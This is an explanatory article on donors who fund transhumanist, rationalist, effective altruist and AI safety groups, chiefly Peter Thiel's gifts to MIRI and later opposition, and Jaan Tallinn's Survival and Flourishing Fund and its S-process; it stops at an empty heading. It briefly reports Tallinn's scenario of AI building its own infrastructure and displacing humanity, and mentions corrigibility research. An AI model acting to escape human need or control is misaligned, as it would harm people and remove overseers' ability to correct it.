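# Shared funders of transhumanist, rationalist, longtermist and AI safety organizations

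## What the movements are, and how gifts to them are traced

Since about 2000, a few wealthy people have funded organizations in four overlapping movements: transhumanism and life extension, the rationalist community, effective altruism and longtermism, and AI safety. The best known are the investor Peter Thiel, the Skype co-developer Jaan Tallinn, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, the businessman Elon Musk, and Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. A shared funder is a donor who has given to organizations in two or more of these movements. People disagree about what such a donor's gifts show, partly because the records are incomplete and easy to add up wrongly.

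### The four movements

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to extend life and enhance human abilities well beyond present limits. Its first organized form was extropianism, which took shape in the early 1990s around Max More's Extropy Institute, as Émile Torres recounts in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* Later groups have mostly worked on aging and death. The Methuselah Foundation and the SENS Research Foundation funded research on repairing the damage aging does to the body, and the Alcor Life Extension Foundation stores the dead at very low temperatures in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Donors to aging research need not be transhumanists, since people can want a treatment for aging for the same reasons they want one for cancer.

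The rationalist community grew around the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, and the forum LessWrong. According to Brennan in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, its stated concern is to help people make good decisions and reach true beliefs, though AI has been a central topic from the start. Typical organizations are Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, and the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches workshops on reasoning. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, belongs equally to this community and to AI safety.

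Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. A small group of philosophers and charity workers in Oxford chose the name in 2011, according to *Information Visualization for Effective Altruism* (2022). The Centre for Effective Altruism organizes the movement, 80,000 Hours gives career advice, and GiveWell recommends charities, mostly in global health. Longtermism is the view that effects on the long-term future are among the most important considerations in ethics. Many effective altruists hold this view, but many do not, and some EA gifts, such as those for malaria nets made on GiveWell's advice, have no obvious connection to AI or the far future. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research center that the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed until it closed in 2024, was a typical longtermist organization.

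AI safety means research and policy work to prevent serious harm, including human extinction, from advanced AI. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field from Bostrom and Yudkowsky to a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned their concerns into a technical agenda. The 2025 paper also finds that EA heavily influenced the field's later development. Nonprofits in the field include the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. AI companies and governments also do AI safety work, so gifts are not the field's only source of funding.

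The movements overlap. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) lists the Future of Humanity Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk among organizations that represent AI safety work, though both are just as much longtermist organizations. Bostrom took part in the extropian movement in the 1990s, and Torres notes in the Truthdig discussion that Bostrom's institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for many years. *Whose Safety?* (2026) describes AI safety researchers as a community with common methods and "overlapping funding networks". Because of this overlap, the definition of a shared funder, read literally, would include anyone who had donated once to MIRI. Donors who gave to separate organizations in separate movements are more informative.

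Torres, a philosopher, and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru named the whole cluster TESCREAL. DAIR, Gebru's research institute, dates the name to 2023 on its page *TESCREAL*. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism (the expectation that people will soon create a superhuman intelligence), cosmism (transhumanism plus the settlement and re-engineering of the universe), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres treat these as one bundle. According to Jaiswal's summary of their paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), they hold that a handful of current and former billionaires have put tens of billions of dollars into it. Brennan and other critics reply that people who share some premises often reject one another's conclusions, so support for one of the seven is poor evidence of support for the rest.

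### Following a gift

The best records come from private foundations in the United States, charities that usually get their money from one person or family. Each must file a yearly return, Form 990-PF. The US tax agency's *Instructions for Form 990-PF* (2026) tell foundations to list every grant they paid during the year and to describe its purpose in more detail than "grant" or "contribution". A second list covers grants that the foundation approved during the year but had not yet paid. A grant can appear on the second list one year and on the first list the next, so anyone who adds up both lists over several years may count it twice.

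Foundations must also disclose who gave to them, as the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications* explains, so an outsider can see where their money comes from and where it goes. The IRS says most other charities can keep their donors' names private. These charities file a different return, Form 990, and IRS instructions require them to list each domestic organization that received more than $5,000 from them. An outsider can therefore usually trace money from an ordinary charity to the next recipient, but not back to the giver. Gifts that people make from their own bank accounts leave no public tax record.

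Donor-advised funds make gifts even harder to trace. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity, called the sponsor. According to the IRS, the sponsor has legal control over the money once the donor pays it in, but the donor keeps the right to advise on where it goes. Sponsors nearly always follow this advice, according to *DAF-to-DAF Giving Reached $7 Billion in 2024*, a critical study from the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank. Helen Flannery, quoted by TaxProf Blog, points out that sponsors report their grantees in aggregate rather than by account. A large sponsor's tax return could therefore show a grant to MIRI, for example, but not which client's account it came from. A foundation can also pay its own money into a donor-advised fund and count the payment toward the minimum it must legally distribute each year. Private foundations gave $3.2 billion to national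 donor-advised funds in 2022, according to the Institute's *Private Foundations Gave $3.2 Billion in Grants to National Donor-Advised Funds* (2024).

Funders' own grant databases fill some of the gaps, since they often state the reason for a grant, but they cover only what the funder chooses to publish. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a survey of grantmakers in the field, could count only the public AI safety grants of Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker funded mainly by Moskovitz and Tuna, and treats its nonpublic grants as unknown. Independent databases can be skewed by which donors they include. Rice's *Donations List Website tutorial and request for feedback* describes a public collection of donations by foundations and individuals, and the individuals come mostly from the EA and rationalist communities. A search of it would show a lot of overlap between those two communities, partly because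 its compilers looked for donors there.

Recipients also publish donor lists. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes Tallinn's money, among the AI safety nonprofit's principal supporters. The $30 million is the total committed in 2025, which may differ from the amount paid that year.

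Intermediaries can hide who received a gift or who chose the recipient. A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that receives money on behalf of a project without charity status of its own, so the donor's return lists the sponsor. Lightcone, for example, long operated as part of the Center for Applied Rationality, so a gift for LessWrong could look like a gift for reasoning workshops. A regrantor is a person who distributes a budget from a funder at their own discretion. The records may then show both the funder and the recipient, even if the funder has never heard of the recipient. Some donors also choose to stay out of the records. *A donor's biggest decision*, which recommends regrantors, is by an anonymous donor who reports gifts of up to millions of dollars.

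A hypothetical example shows how this affects totals. A donor's foundation pays $1 million into a donor-advised fund. On the donor's advice, the fund's sponsor sends the money to a grantmaking EA charity, where a regrantor picks a small AI safety lab to receive it.

| Payer | Recipient | Public record | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor's foundation | Fund sponsor | Form 990-PF | $1 million |
| Fund sponsor | EA grantmaking charity | Form 990, without the donor's name | $1 million |
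| EA grantmaking charity | AI safety lab | Form 990 and the charity's own database | $1 million |

Adding the three entries gives $3 million, although the lab has only $1 million to spend. Dropping the first entry, because the fund sponsor belongs to no movement, still gives $2 million, half of it for EA and half for AI safety. If the charity and the lab both thank the donor by name, one gift can make the donor look like a funder of two movements. Counting the money once, either when it leaves the donor or when it reaches the group that spends it, avoids these errors. Neither is always possible, because records of the donor's payment may not show where the money ends up, and records of the final payment may not show who donated it.

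Real tallies can also count the same money twice. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) says that some money may appear in two rows of its table, as when Coefficient Giving funds a group that the table also lists, but that the effect is probably small. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* raises the same problem with national fundraising groups, many of which pass their money through GiveWell. The Institute for Policy Studies estimates that, across American philanthropy, sponsors of donor-advised funds sent one another $7.5 billion in 2024, nearly 12 percent of what such funds reported as grants.

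Sorting gifts by movement also requires deciding which movement each recipient belongs to. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* assigns each of the 89 organizations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2025 to one or two cause areas. For each area it gives a minimum total, which counts only the organizations that clearly belong there. Few of the sums cited in arguments about shared funders include such a minimum.

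### Kinds of money

Some types of gift are stronger evidence than others that a donor supports the recipient. General support, which the recipient may spend on anything within its mission, comes closest to an endorsement of the organization. A project grant pays for a named piece of work. A donor who funds one conference or study at a transhumanist charity may be interested only in that work. Prizes reward a result, and the donor often does not know in advance who will win.

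A matching pledge is a donor's promise to add money in proportion to what a group raises from others, up to a limit, so the donor may end up paying less than the announced figure. Matching can also lead people to credit the same money twice. In an example from a commenter on *FarmKind a new animal fundraising platform is live*, Alice puts up $1 to match Bob's $1, and the organizer tells each of them that they caused $2 of donations. The two claims add up to $4, although only $2 was donated.

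Equity investments differ from all of these because the investor receives shares and may get back far more than they paid. In the Truthdig discussion, Gebru describes the AI company Anthropic as having received hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruism. The people she has in mind did have ties to the movement, but their money bought a stake in the company. One can reasonably argue that such an investment also shows conviction, but it should be listed separately, because a total in the tens of billions means something quite different if it includes equity purchases. A foundation's program-related investment falls in between. The IRS defines it as one that mainly serves a charitable purpose and has no substantial aim of producing income or capital gains.

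### Four explanations of a shared funder

If careful tracing shows that the same donor funded, for example, a life-extension charity and an AI safety institute, there are at least four explanations, and they can all be true at once.

A single ideology may motivate all of a donor's gifts to these movements. The best evidence would be a statement from the donor, especially one made at the time of giving, that justifies the gifts by the same picture of the future. It would also help to find that these movements receive most of the donor's total giving, that the donor chose the recipients personally, and that the money stopped when a recipient abandoned the shared view. The recipient's reputation is not enough to establish the donor's motive. An earlier version of DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* labels a $665 million gift to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced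 technology, a "TESCREAL donation", but this label classifies the recipient and doesn't show why the donor gave.

Alternatively, a donor may simply have several interests, as when rich people fund both opera houses and cancer wards. Different stated reasons for different gifts would favour this reading. So would gifts that are a small share of the donor's total giving, such as $200,000 for cryonics from someone who gives away $500 million. Large EA funders are harder to classify. Brennan describes them as holding a "portfolio" of charities, some for people alive now and some for future people. These funders have one guiding principle, doing as much good as possible, but they need a separate argument for each cause and could stop funding AI safety without giving up the principle.

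Sometimes donors do not choose the grants themselves. Tallinn's fund uses a calculation to turn several evaluators' judgments into grants, and Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed more than $60 million in 2025, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. If two donors who use the same adviser have similar grant lists, the similarity is mostly evidence about the adviser. Records of who recommended each grant would help test this explanation, as would checking whether the pattern changes when the adviser changes. A donor's name on a grant is therefore weak evidence of the donor's beliefs, though the grants could still be part of an ideological project, because the advisers may have an ideology of their own.

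The last explanation for shared funders is that the field is small. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a guide for mathematicians who want to enter the field, lists four grantmakers and seven research institutes. If two of those grantmakers each supported four of the seven institutes, they would share at least one, even without coordinating. The real field is larger than that list, but overlap is still more likely wherever few donors fund few recipients. Support from funders outside these movements would favour this explanation, and one of the four grantmakers in the guide is the UK government's AI Security Institute, which is not a transhumanist donor. The field's size explains well why several funders support the same AI safety nonprofit, but it does much less to explain why someone who funds AI safety also funds research on aging.

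Whether a donor keeps giving after a quarrel with the recipient is useful evidence of the donor's motives. A donor who stops over a point of doctrine probably cared about the doctrine. One who continues may value the recipient's talent, be following an adviser, or see nobody else doing the work. But continued giving does not by itself rule out a shared ideology, since the two may have disagreed over tactics and still want the same future.

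## Peter Thiel: early patron, later opponent

Peter Thiel co-founded PayPal in 1998 and was the first outside investor in Facebook. From 2005 he funded work on AI, aging and floating cities, and several of the groups he supported were transhumanist or rationalist. Twenty years later he told an audience that the Antichrist would be someone like Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose institute he had helped to fund. Thiel explained his gifts when he made them and later explained why he had changed his mind, so readers can check his later account against his earlier one.

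### The gifts

Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer*, which quotes a book about OpenAI, dates Thiel's first funding for the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) to 2005. A year later, Thiel, the institute and the inventor Ray Kurzweil started the Singularity Summit, a conference at Stanford that became a meeting place for futurists, transhumanists and AI researchers. Thiel provided matching funds for the institute's donation drives in 2006 and 2007. The interviewer in Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'* describes him as an adviser to the institute and recalls a party of perhaps 100 people at his San Francisco house to launch the second summit.

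MIRI's *Top Contributors* credits the Thiel Foundation with a total of $1,627,000. MIRI says its totals for recent donors include "matching funds leveraged", which seems to mean money others added because of the gift. If it counted past donors the same way, Thiel may have given less than the list suggests. He may also have given more, because he set up the foundation only in 2006 and the total may omit any personal gifts from 2005. Inside Philanthropy's *Thiel Foundation* gives the same figure but may have taken it from MIRI.

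Two winter campaigns account for nearly a third of that total. In the winter of 2013–14, Thiel offered MIRI up to $250,000 in matching funds. He gave three dollars for each dollar from donors who had previously given less than $5,000 and now gave at least that much, and matched other gifts dollar for dollar. The campaign reached the cap, which would have taken only about $83,000 from other donors if every gift had qualified for the higher rate. For MIRI's *2014 winter matching challenge* (2014), Thiel pledged $150,000 outright and another $100,000 if others matched it, which they did. The $150,000 is better evidence of his support than the matching funds because it didn't depend on other donors.

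In 2006 Thiel announced $3.5 million for anti-aging research, more than twice the total he gave MIRI. Parloff's Fortune profile *Peter Thiel disagrees with you* (2014) names Aubrey de Grey, who founded the SENS Research Foundation, as an early beneficiary. De Grey told Parloff that the first person who will live to 1,000 is probably already alive.

In 2008 Thiel co-founded the Seasteading Institute, which aimed to build floating cities outside the reach of existing governments. Inside Philanthropy puts his gifts to it at more than $1 million. By 2014, according to Parloff, he spoke of the project almost in the past tense and called it hard to do "both technologically and culturally".

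Thiel also funded Leverage Research, a Bay Area group interested in psychology and social change that moved in the same circles as MIRI. In 2013, Leverage and MIRI held a joint launch party for a book on the dangers of AI. The introduction to *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024), a podcast transcript with commentary, says that he funded Leverage "for many years", without giving an amount, and that he spoke at the first Effective Altruism Summit in 2013. These are his closest known links to effective altruism, though speaking at the conference is weak evidence that he agreed with its hosts.

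The Thiel Fellowship, which he launched in late 2010 as "20 Under 20", offered 20 young people $100,000 each over two years to pursue their own projects instead of going to college. Each class cost up to $2 million, more than MIRI lists him as giving over two decades. Some fellows had ties to the rationalist community, but the program was open to anyone with a promising idea, and Thiel presented it as a protest against an "education bubble". Another program, Breakout Labs, gave foundation money to startups too speculative for ordinary investors. By 2014 it had supported 19 startups, including one that received $350,000 and grew leather from animal cells.

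MIRI received a small share of the foundation's money. Parloff reports that the foundation gave away $13 million to $15 million a year, so the $250,000 that Thiel pledged to MIRI in December 2014 was less than 2 percent of a year's giving. The foundation also gave at least $400,000 to the Ayn Rand Institute, according to Inside Philanthropy, and funded groups that study the French thinker René Girard, whose theory of imitation had impressed Thiel at university. These small shares suggest that Thiel had several interests rather than a single cause, although life extension was clearly more than a minor one.

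### The "Breakthrough Philanthropy" evening

The best evidence that Thiel saw some of these groups as belonging together is an event he held in late 2010. He invited a couple of hundred wealthy acquaintances to an auditorium at San Francisco's Palace of Fine Arts, where eight nonprofits each had about five minutes to present their work. According to Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley’s Wealthy to Back “Breakthrough” Philanthropic Causes*, the Thiel Foundation would match guests' donations to any of the eight dollar for dollar if they gave before New Year's Day, up to $1,000 per organization per guest.

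A guest who cared only about aging could therefore draw no more than $1,000 from Thiel. The full match required a guest to give $1,000 to each of the eight groups. Xconomy's reporter guessed that 200 people were there, so Thiel would have owed at most $1.6 million, and only if every guest had given $1,000 to every group.

The largest gift that observers connected with the evening came from the Arizona businessman Jason Hope, not from Thiel. Fight Aging!'s *$500,000 for the SENS Foundation from the Breakthrough Philanthropy Meeting* reports that Hope gave SENS $500,000 soon afterwards. If the gift qualified for the match at all, Thiel owed $1,000 on it. The blog's author suspected that long networking behind the scenes had done more than the presentations to secure Hope's gift. One attendee quoted on the blog was surprised at how many guests already had ties to at least one of the groups.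 So the evening brought together a circle of donors that largely existed already, which is some support for the view that shared funders are partly a product of a small field.

Thiel explained his choice by distinguishing "extensive" technology, which takes something that works and copies it more widely, from "intensive" technology, which takes the best that exists and makes it dramatically better. He admitted that the eight groups might sound "really weird and really strange" to outsiders, but argued that anything truly new would. The Foresight Institute's *Foresight presents in Thiel Foundation fundraiser* reproduces his remarks to the San Francisco Chronicle, in which he added a social reason. He thought Americans had become pessimistic partly because they no longer expected things to get dramatically better, and that a "technological vision of the future" was the way to tell them a positive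 story.

The eight groups are mixed evidence on whether this amounts to an ideology or was a taste for neglected technical bets.

| Organization | Work | Close to transhumanism? | Neglected technical bet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight Institute | Nanotechnology | Yes | Yes |
| Humanity Plus | Advocacy of transhumanism | Yes | No, mainly advocacy |
| Santa Fe Institute | Science of complex systems | No | No, established basic research |
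| Seasteading Institute | Floating cities | Loosely | Partly, but the aim was political |
| SENS Foundation | Repairing the damage of aging | Yes | Yes |
| Singularity Institute | Making advanced AI safe | Yes | Yes |
| Singularity University | Teaching about fast-moving technologies | Yes | No, mainly education |
| X Prize Foundation | Prizes for technical feats | Loosely | Technical, but already famous |

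Transhumanism explains five of the eight reasonably well. A taste for neglected bets explains three, or five on a generous reading that includes seasteading and the X Prize. The Santa Fe Institute fits neither explanation, because it was a respected scientific center with no particular device to build and no program for changing human beings. Seasteading involves engineering, but Thiel's libertarian politics explain it better than his interest in technology or any wish to live forever.

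His theory of stagnation explains more of the list. Parloff writes that from about 2008, Thiel argued that computing had advanced quickly since the 1970s but progress had been disappointing in energy, transport, medicine and space travel, and that this had held down incomes. He chose his charities partly to publicize the argument. He told Parloff that a good cause should do some good itself and also draw attention to "a broader set of issues". SENS, the X Prize and lab-grown leather all fit that purpose. The Singularity Institute fits it less well, since computing was the one field Thiel thought was doing fine.

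Thiel believed that without growth, political instability would lead to global conflict, which might end in human extinction through nuclear war, engineered disease or some other catastrophe. He called this outcome a "secular apocalypse" in a 2007 essay. One can fairly call this stagnation theory an ideology rather than just a taste for odd projects, but it isn't the bundle that Gebru and Torres describe, because it doesn't depend on a coming superintelligence, the settlement of space or the moral weight of future generations. Thiel shared MIRI's fear of extinction, but he favored faster technological progress as the remedy.

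### When and why he stopped

MIRI names the Thiel Foundation as a past contributor in its list, last updated on April 30, 2026, which by MIRI's rule means the foundation gave less than $500 in the preceding five years. Thiel's last announced pledge appears to date from December 2014. He therefore stopped giving sometime between early 2015 and the spring of 2021, and his own account suggests he stopped near the beginning of that period.

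That account has become well known through Thiel's phrase that the institute went from "transhumanist" to "Luddite" (someone who opposes new machinery). Many people know the phrase from his January 2023 speech at the Oxford Union, which New Savanna's *Peter Thiel's second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023) transcribes in part, but he had already used it at Stanford. The program of Stanford's *Academic Freedom Conference* (2022) lists his talk "The End of the Future" for November 4, 2022, and the blogger agoat4zazzie, in *Peter Thiel's Oxford Union Speech (2023)*, calls the Oxford speech a confusing remake of that talk. The Stanford talk appears to be the original source of the phrase.

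The two versions are much the same. Thiel said that in the early 2000s, people at the Singularity Institute thought AI would be the most important technology in history and wanted to make sure it was friendly. Around 2015, he noticed that they no longer seemed to be pushing hard to build it and had become gloomy about where it would lead. He said the group had "devolved" into something like a camp at the Burning Man desert festival. He took an April 2022 post by Yudkowsky as confirmation. The post announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". It argued that humanity would not solve the problem of aligning AI with human interests and could at best fail a little less shamefully.

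The 2015 date in this story matches the last known pledge, and MIRI did become more pessimistic over the years, but other parts look doubtful. At Stanford, Thiel described his involvement with these groups as peripheral, although he had advised them, hosted their guests at home and helped start their conference. MIRI had also been open about its worries while he was still donating. When Thiel matched donations in 2013, MIRI's list of recent achievements included a paper called *Racing to the Precipice*, the launch party for a book on how AI might end the human era, and an analysis of AI risk. In its 2014 appeal, MIRI advertised a paper on "corrigibility", the property that lets people correct an AI system or shut it down. An attentive donor would have known that MIRI was not trying to build AI as fast as possible. Either Thiel did not follow the details closely, which would be easy with a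 gift of this size, or he knew about the caution and minded it only later.

Thiel may also have had reasons he did not mention. By 2014 he was losing interest in seasteading as well, so the end of his gifts to MIRI may have been part of a wider change in his giving. Grantable's *The Thiel Foundation*, which draws on tax filings, shows the foundation's annual grants falling from $9.8 million in 2021 to $1.0 million in 2024. The largest grant of 2024, $426,775, went to DonorsTrust, a sponsor of donor-advised funds, so the filing doesn't show the final recipient. Most of the rest went to individuals and to work connected with Girard.

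### From critic to adversary

By 2024 Thiel was criticizing the whole milieu as well as the institute. In a live interview that February, *Political Theology* (Conversations with Tyler, 2024), the economist Tyler Cowen asked him why he was not a Calvinist. Thiel replied that Calvinists believe people are too depraved to think well, and that effective altruists and Bay Area rationalists believe nearly the same thing. He said they present themselves as rational but privately believe that their minds are full of errors and that they can only hope to be a bit less wrong. He opposed both Calvinism and "so-called rationalism".

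This complaint was mostly about attitude, but Thiel's substantive objection in the same interview was about government. He accepted that fears about AI, nuclear weapons and engineered diseases should be taken seriously, but he wanted to add totalitarian world government to the list of existential risks and found it at least as frightening as the others. He worried that if the only way to control a dangerous technology is to police it everywhere, the policing might be worse than the technology.

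On Joe Rogan's podcast that August he applied this to AI policy. He said the RAND Corporation was promoting global limits on computing power, which sounded to him even worse than the dangers they were meant to prevent. He said he did not like effective altruists but thought that "this time around they are winning the arguments", and he expected governments to regulate AI heavily or even outlaw it. He also conceded a good deal to them. *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* records that he thought companies would probably promise a careful approach and then cut corners. He allowed that decades of slow technological progress might have kept the world from blowing itself up. He also said he would probably want to become a Luddite too if the best story Silicon Valley could tell was that humans would go the way of horses.

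A forum post, *EA as Antichrist*, reconstructs the argument behind these remarks. According to the post, Thiel thinks AI will be less transformative than its critics fear, and so less dangerous. He also thinks stopping AI would be harmful, because AI is the only major source of technological growth in sight and people in a stagnant world will fight over a fixed pool of resources. Society should therefore accept more risk from new technology in return for growth. Thiel had described the same link between stagnation and conflict to Fortune ten years earlier. The weak point is the claim that AI will not be that transformative, which was already debatable in 2024 and has become much harder to defend since. If AI turns out to be as powerful as MIRI expected, the harm from stagnation is no longer enough to show that stopping AI would be a mistake.

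Thiel's religious language grew stronger over the same period. Peter Robinson, who interviewed him for the Hoover Institution's *Apocalypse Now*, summed up Thiel's position as a warning that people worry too much about Armageddon and too little about the Antichrist, meaning a single world government. In September 2025 Thiel gave a series of private lectures on the subject, and the Washington Post obtained recordings. In the first lecture, he said the Antichrist would have been an evil scientist a few centuries ago. In this century, he said, it would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone "like Greta [Thunberg] or Eliezer [Yudkowsky]".

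Accounts of the lectures often add that Thiel called such people "legionnaires of the Antichrist". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel warns the Antichrist and apocalypse are linked*, ties that phrase to Thunberg in particular and separately reports that Thiel paired her with Yudkowsky. The distinction is small, since Thiel plainly put both in the same category. His wording "someone like" does matter, because he was describing a type of person who might win power by promising safety, not claiming that Yudkowsky was the Antichrist.

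By early February 2026, Thiel had given another closed talk on the Antichrist, this time in Paris, which Le Monde and Politico covered. According to Lichtenberg, he now links the Antichrist to the "end of modernity", a loss of faith in reason, institutions and international cooperation, and treats environmentalism, technology regulation and global governance as signs of it. AI safety is only one of his targets. He makes the same complaint about Yudkowsky as about climate activists, that they would give a central authority the power to halt progress.

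### Opposite reasons for the same gift

The most likely explanation for the break is that Thiel and MIRI had valued the same research for opposite reasons. MIRI wanted to learn how to make powerful AI safe because it expected a catastrophe otherwise. Thiel, by his own account, wanted to build such AI soon and saw safety research as a sensible precaution. As long as superhuman AI seemed remote, this difference had little practical effect, and both could support a small institute working on "friendly" AI. Once MIRI concluded that the precaution had failed and that people should slow AI development, funding MIRI no longer served Thiel's purpose.

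Much of the evidence for this comes from Thiel's speeches of 2022 and 2023, and people tend to make their past motives sound more consistent than they were. By then he also had political commitments and investments in AI companies that gave him reasons to dislike calls for restraint. But what he told the Chronicle in 2010 supports his account. He said the research he was promoting should make Americans more hopeful about technology, and a donor who mainly wanted to warn them about it would be unlikely to say that. He was speaking of all eight groups, though, so the remark doesn't show what he wanted from the Singularity Institute in particular.

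If Thiel stopped giving because MIRI's outlook had changed, his giving was ideological, but the ideology was technological acceleration, which much of the AI safety movement now opposes. Gebru and Torres could answer that Thiel and Yudkowsky once wanted the same transhumanist future and later disagreed about how to reach it. Thiel's phrase "from transhumanist to Luddite" gives this answer some support, since it implies that he liked the institute when it was transhumanist. The answer fits the years before 2015 better than the years since. Including Thiel's $1.6 million in a total for AI safety is also misleading if the total is meant to measure support for the cause, because he says he wanted AI to arrive sooner.

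## Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, has spent much of his fortune trying to slow the development of AI, which Thiel wanted sooner. Kahn (2020) wrote in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* that Tallinn had arguably done more about the danger from AI than any other technology investor, though Elon Musk was far better known for talking about it. Much of Tallinn's giving passes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), so we can infer less about him from his grants than we can about Thiel from his gifts. How much less depends on how SFF's calculation works and who controls it.

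### From Yudkowsky's essays to a fund

In an April 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, Tallinn said he came across Yudkowsky's writing in 2007 or 2008, while still at Skype. Yudkowsky had published about a thousand essays on a blog he shared with another author, so Tallinn wrote software that put them in order and trimmed the comments. He emailed Yudkowsky, met him in 2009 and was "sold" on AI risk as the most important topic in the world. About a year later he spoke at the Singularity Summit, which Thiel had helped start. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed him for *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018*, first met him there.

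Tallinn later helped to found the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. He was also an early investor in the AI companies DeepMind and Anthropic.

Tallinn told Hsu he worries that companies will keep replacing people with AI because it is profitable, until AI can build its own infrastructure and no longer needs anyone. Humans might then fare as badly as the many species they have driven extinct. He expects this within years rather than decades, though with a lot of uncertainty. He favors delay as a remedy. FLI called for a six-month pause in frontier AI development in 2023, and in 2025 it issued a statement that nobody should rush to build superintelligence without broad support from scientists and the public. Asked to picture a good future, Tallinn described one in which people slow down a lot and adopt the AI tools they already have.

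He gave a related reason for supporting Lightcone Infrastructure, the rationalist group that runs LessWrong and the Lighthaven campus in Berkeley. Its founder, Oliver Habryka, wanted to build a lasting physical home for the community interested in AI safety and "all adjacent topics", and Tallinn thought this was a great idea. So by his own account, AI safety motivated at least one of his gifts to the rationalist movement. That supports the single-project reading more than anything Thiel said about MIRI does, although the project here is preventing a catastrophe, which doesn't require believing in living forever.

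*Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* sets out Tallinn's giving policies and his public commitment to give a minimum amount each year from 2020 to 2024. The minimum depended on the price of the cryptocurrency ether. For 2021 it was $14.4 million, which is 20,000 times that year's lowest price of $718.11. *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* reports that he made $22 million of "endpoint grants", a label that seems to exclude money still passing through an intermediary. If so, the figure avoids the double counting that distorts many totals in this field.

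The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) was initially funded through an intermediary. Tallinn donated to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports university researchers, which gave SFF about $2 million in 2019. The money went into a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, from which SFF recommended grants that included $260,000 for LessWrong. SFF's grant list attributes the 2019 money to the donor-advised fund, without naming Tallinn.

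The fund has grown about thirtyfold since then. Most of the yearly figures below are sums of the rounds listed in the fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The figures for 2025 and 2026 come from its later notices.

| Year | Announced total | Remarks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $2.0 million | |
| 2020 | $5.4 million | Two rounds |
| 2021 | $19.4 million | Two rounds |
| 2022 | $18.1 million | Two rounds |
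| 2023 | $42.3 million | Includes $9.6 million from Lightspeed Grants |
| 2024 | $24.0 million | Includes $4.1 million for AI hardware safeguards |
| 2025 | $34.9 million | Includes $9.7 million in matching pledges |
| 2026 | $63.6 million | Main round only |

Some of this money came from the cryptocurrency founder Jed McCaleb, who gave smaller sums than Tallinn in 2020 and 2021, and from FLI, which joined in 2023. Lightspeed Grants was a separate process with its own evaluators, but Tallinn was its largest funder too, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

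### How the S-process sets a grant

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls its method the S-process, or "simulation process". Any charity or fiscally sponsored project can apply, as can companies in some countries. To be guaranteed a place in the round, an applicant also needs a speculation grant, an advance approved by one of SFF's "speculators". Most recipients get the money within a month. Tallinn or an SFF adviser picks the speculators, who base their decisions on the fund's mission, Tallinn's published priorities and their own judgment. SFF reports that more than 95 percent of the applications its evaluators considered in past rounds had a speculation grant, so the speculators largely decide which applications the evaluators consider.

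Evaluators, whom SFF calls recommenders, then assess the applications. In 2024 and 2025 there were twelve, with six in a Main Track and three each in a Freedom Track and a Fairness Track. SFF and the funder together draw up the list of candidates for the role. Tallinn's priorities guide the evaluators, but they may support work outside them. For each application they want to fund, they estimate how much good the first dollar would do, the amount beyond which more money would do no good, and how quickly the value of each additional dollar falls between those points. These estimates form a marginal value curve.

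Suppose an evaluator gives Lab X's first dollar a value of 10, falling in a straight line to zero at $100,000. Lab Y's first dollar is worth only 8, but the value takes until $200,000 to reach zero. After X has received *x* dollars and Y has received *y*, the next dollar is worth

10 × (1 − *x*/100,000) at X and 8 × (1 − *y*/200,000) at Y.

The program always gives the next $1,000 to the lab where it is worth more. X gets the first $20,000, after which its next dollar is worth 8, the same as Y's first. The program then divides the money so that the value of the next dollar falls equally at both labs. If the evaluator has $90,000 to direct, X ends up with $40,000 and Y with $50,000, and the next dollar would be worth 6 at either. Y gets more than X, even though its first dollar was worth less, because it can use a larger sum.

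Tallinn fills in similar curves for the evaluators to show how much he wants to rely on each one. The program gives the next $1,000 to the evaluator he values most at that point, and that evaluator passes it to the applicant they value most. The program then updates every curve and repeats this until the money runs out. The evaluators see one another's numbers, argue about large disagreements in meetings, and revise their numbers. Tallinn can adjust the results at the end.

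If one evaluator strongly favors an applicant and Tallinn gives that evaluator enough weight, the applicant will get money even if the other eleven would give it nothing. SFF also uses a "synthetic mean recommender", a simulated thirteenth evaluator whose curves are the average of the others'. It can direct money to groups that many evaluators like moderately. In 2025 it accounted for $676,000 of the $919,000 that FAR.AI received, more than all the real evaluators combined.

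### Whose choice a grant was

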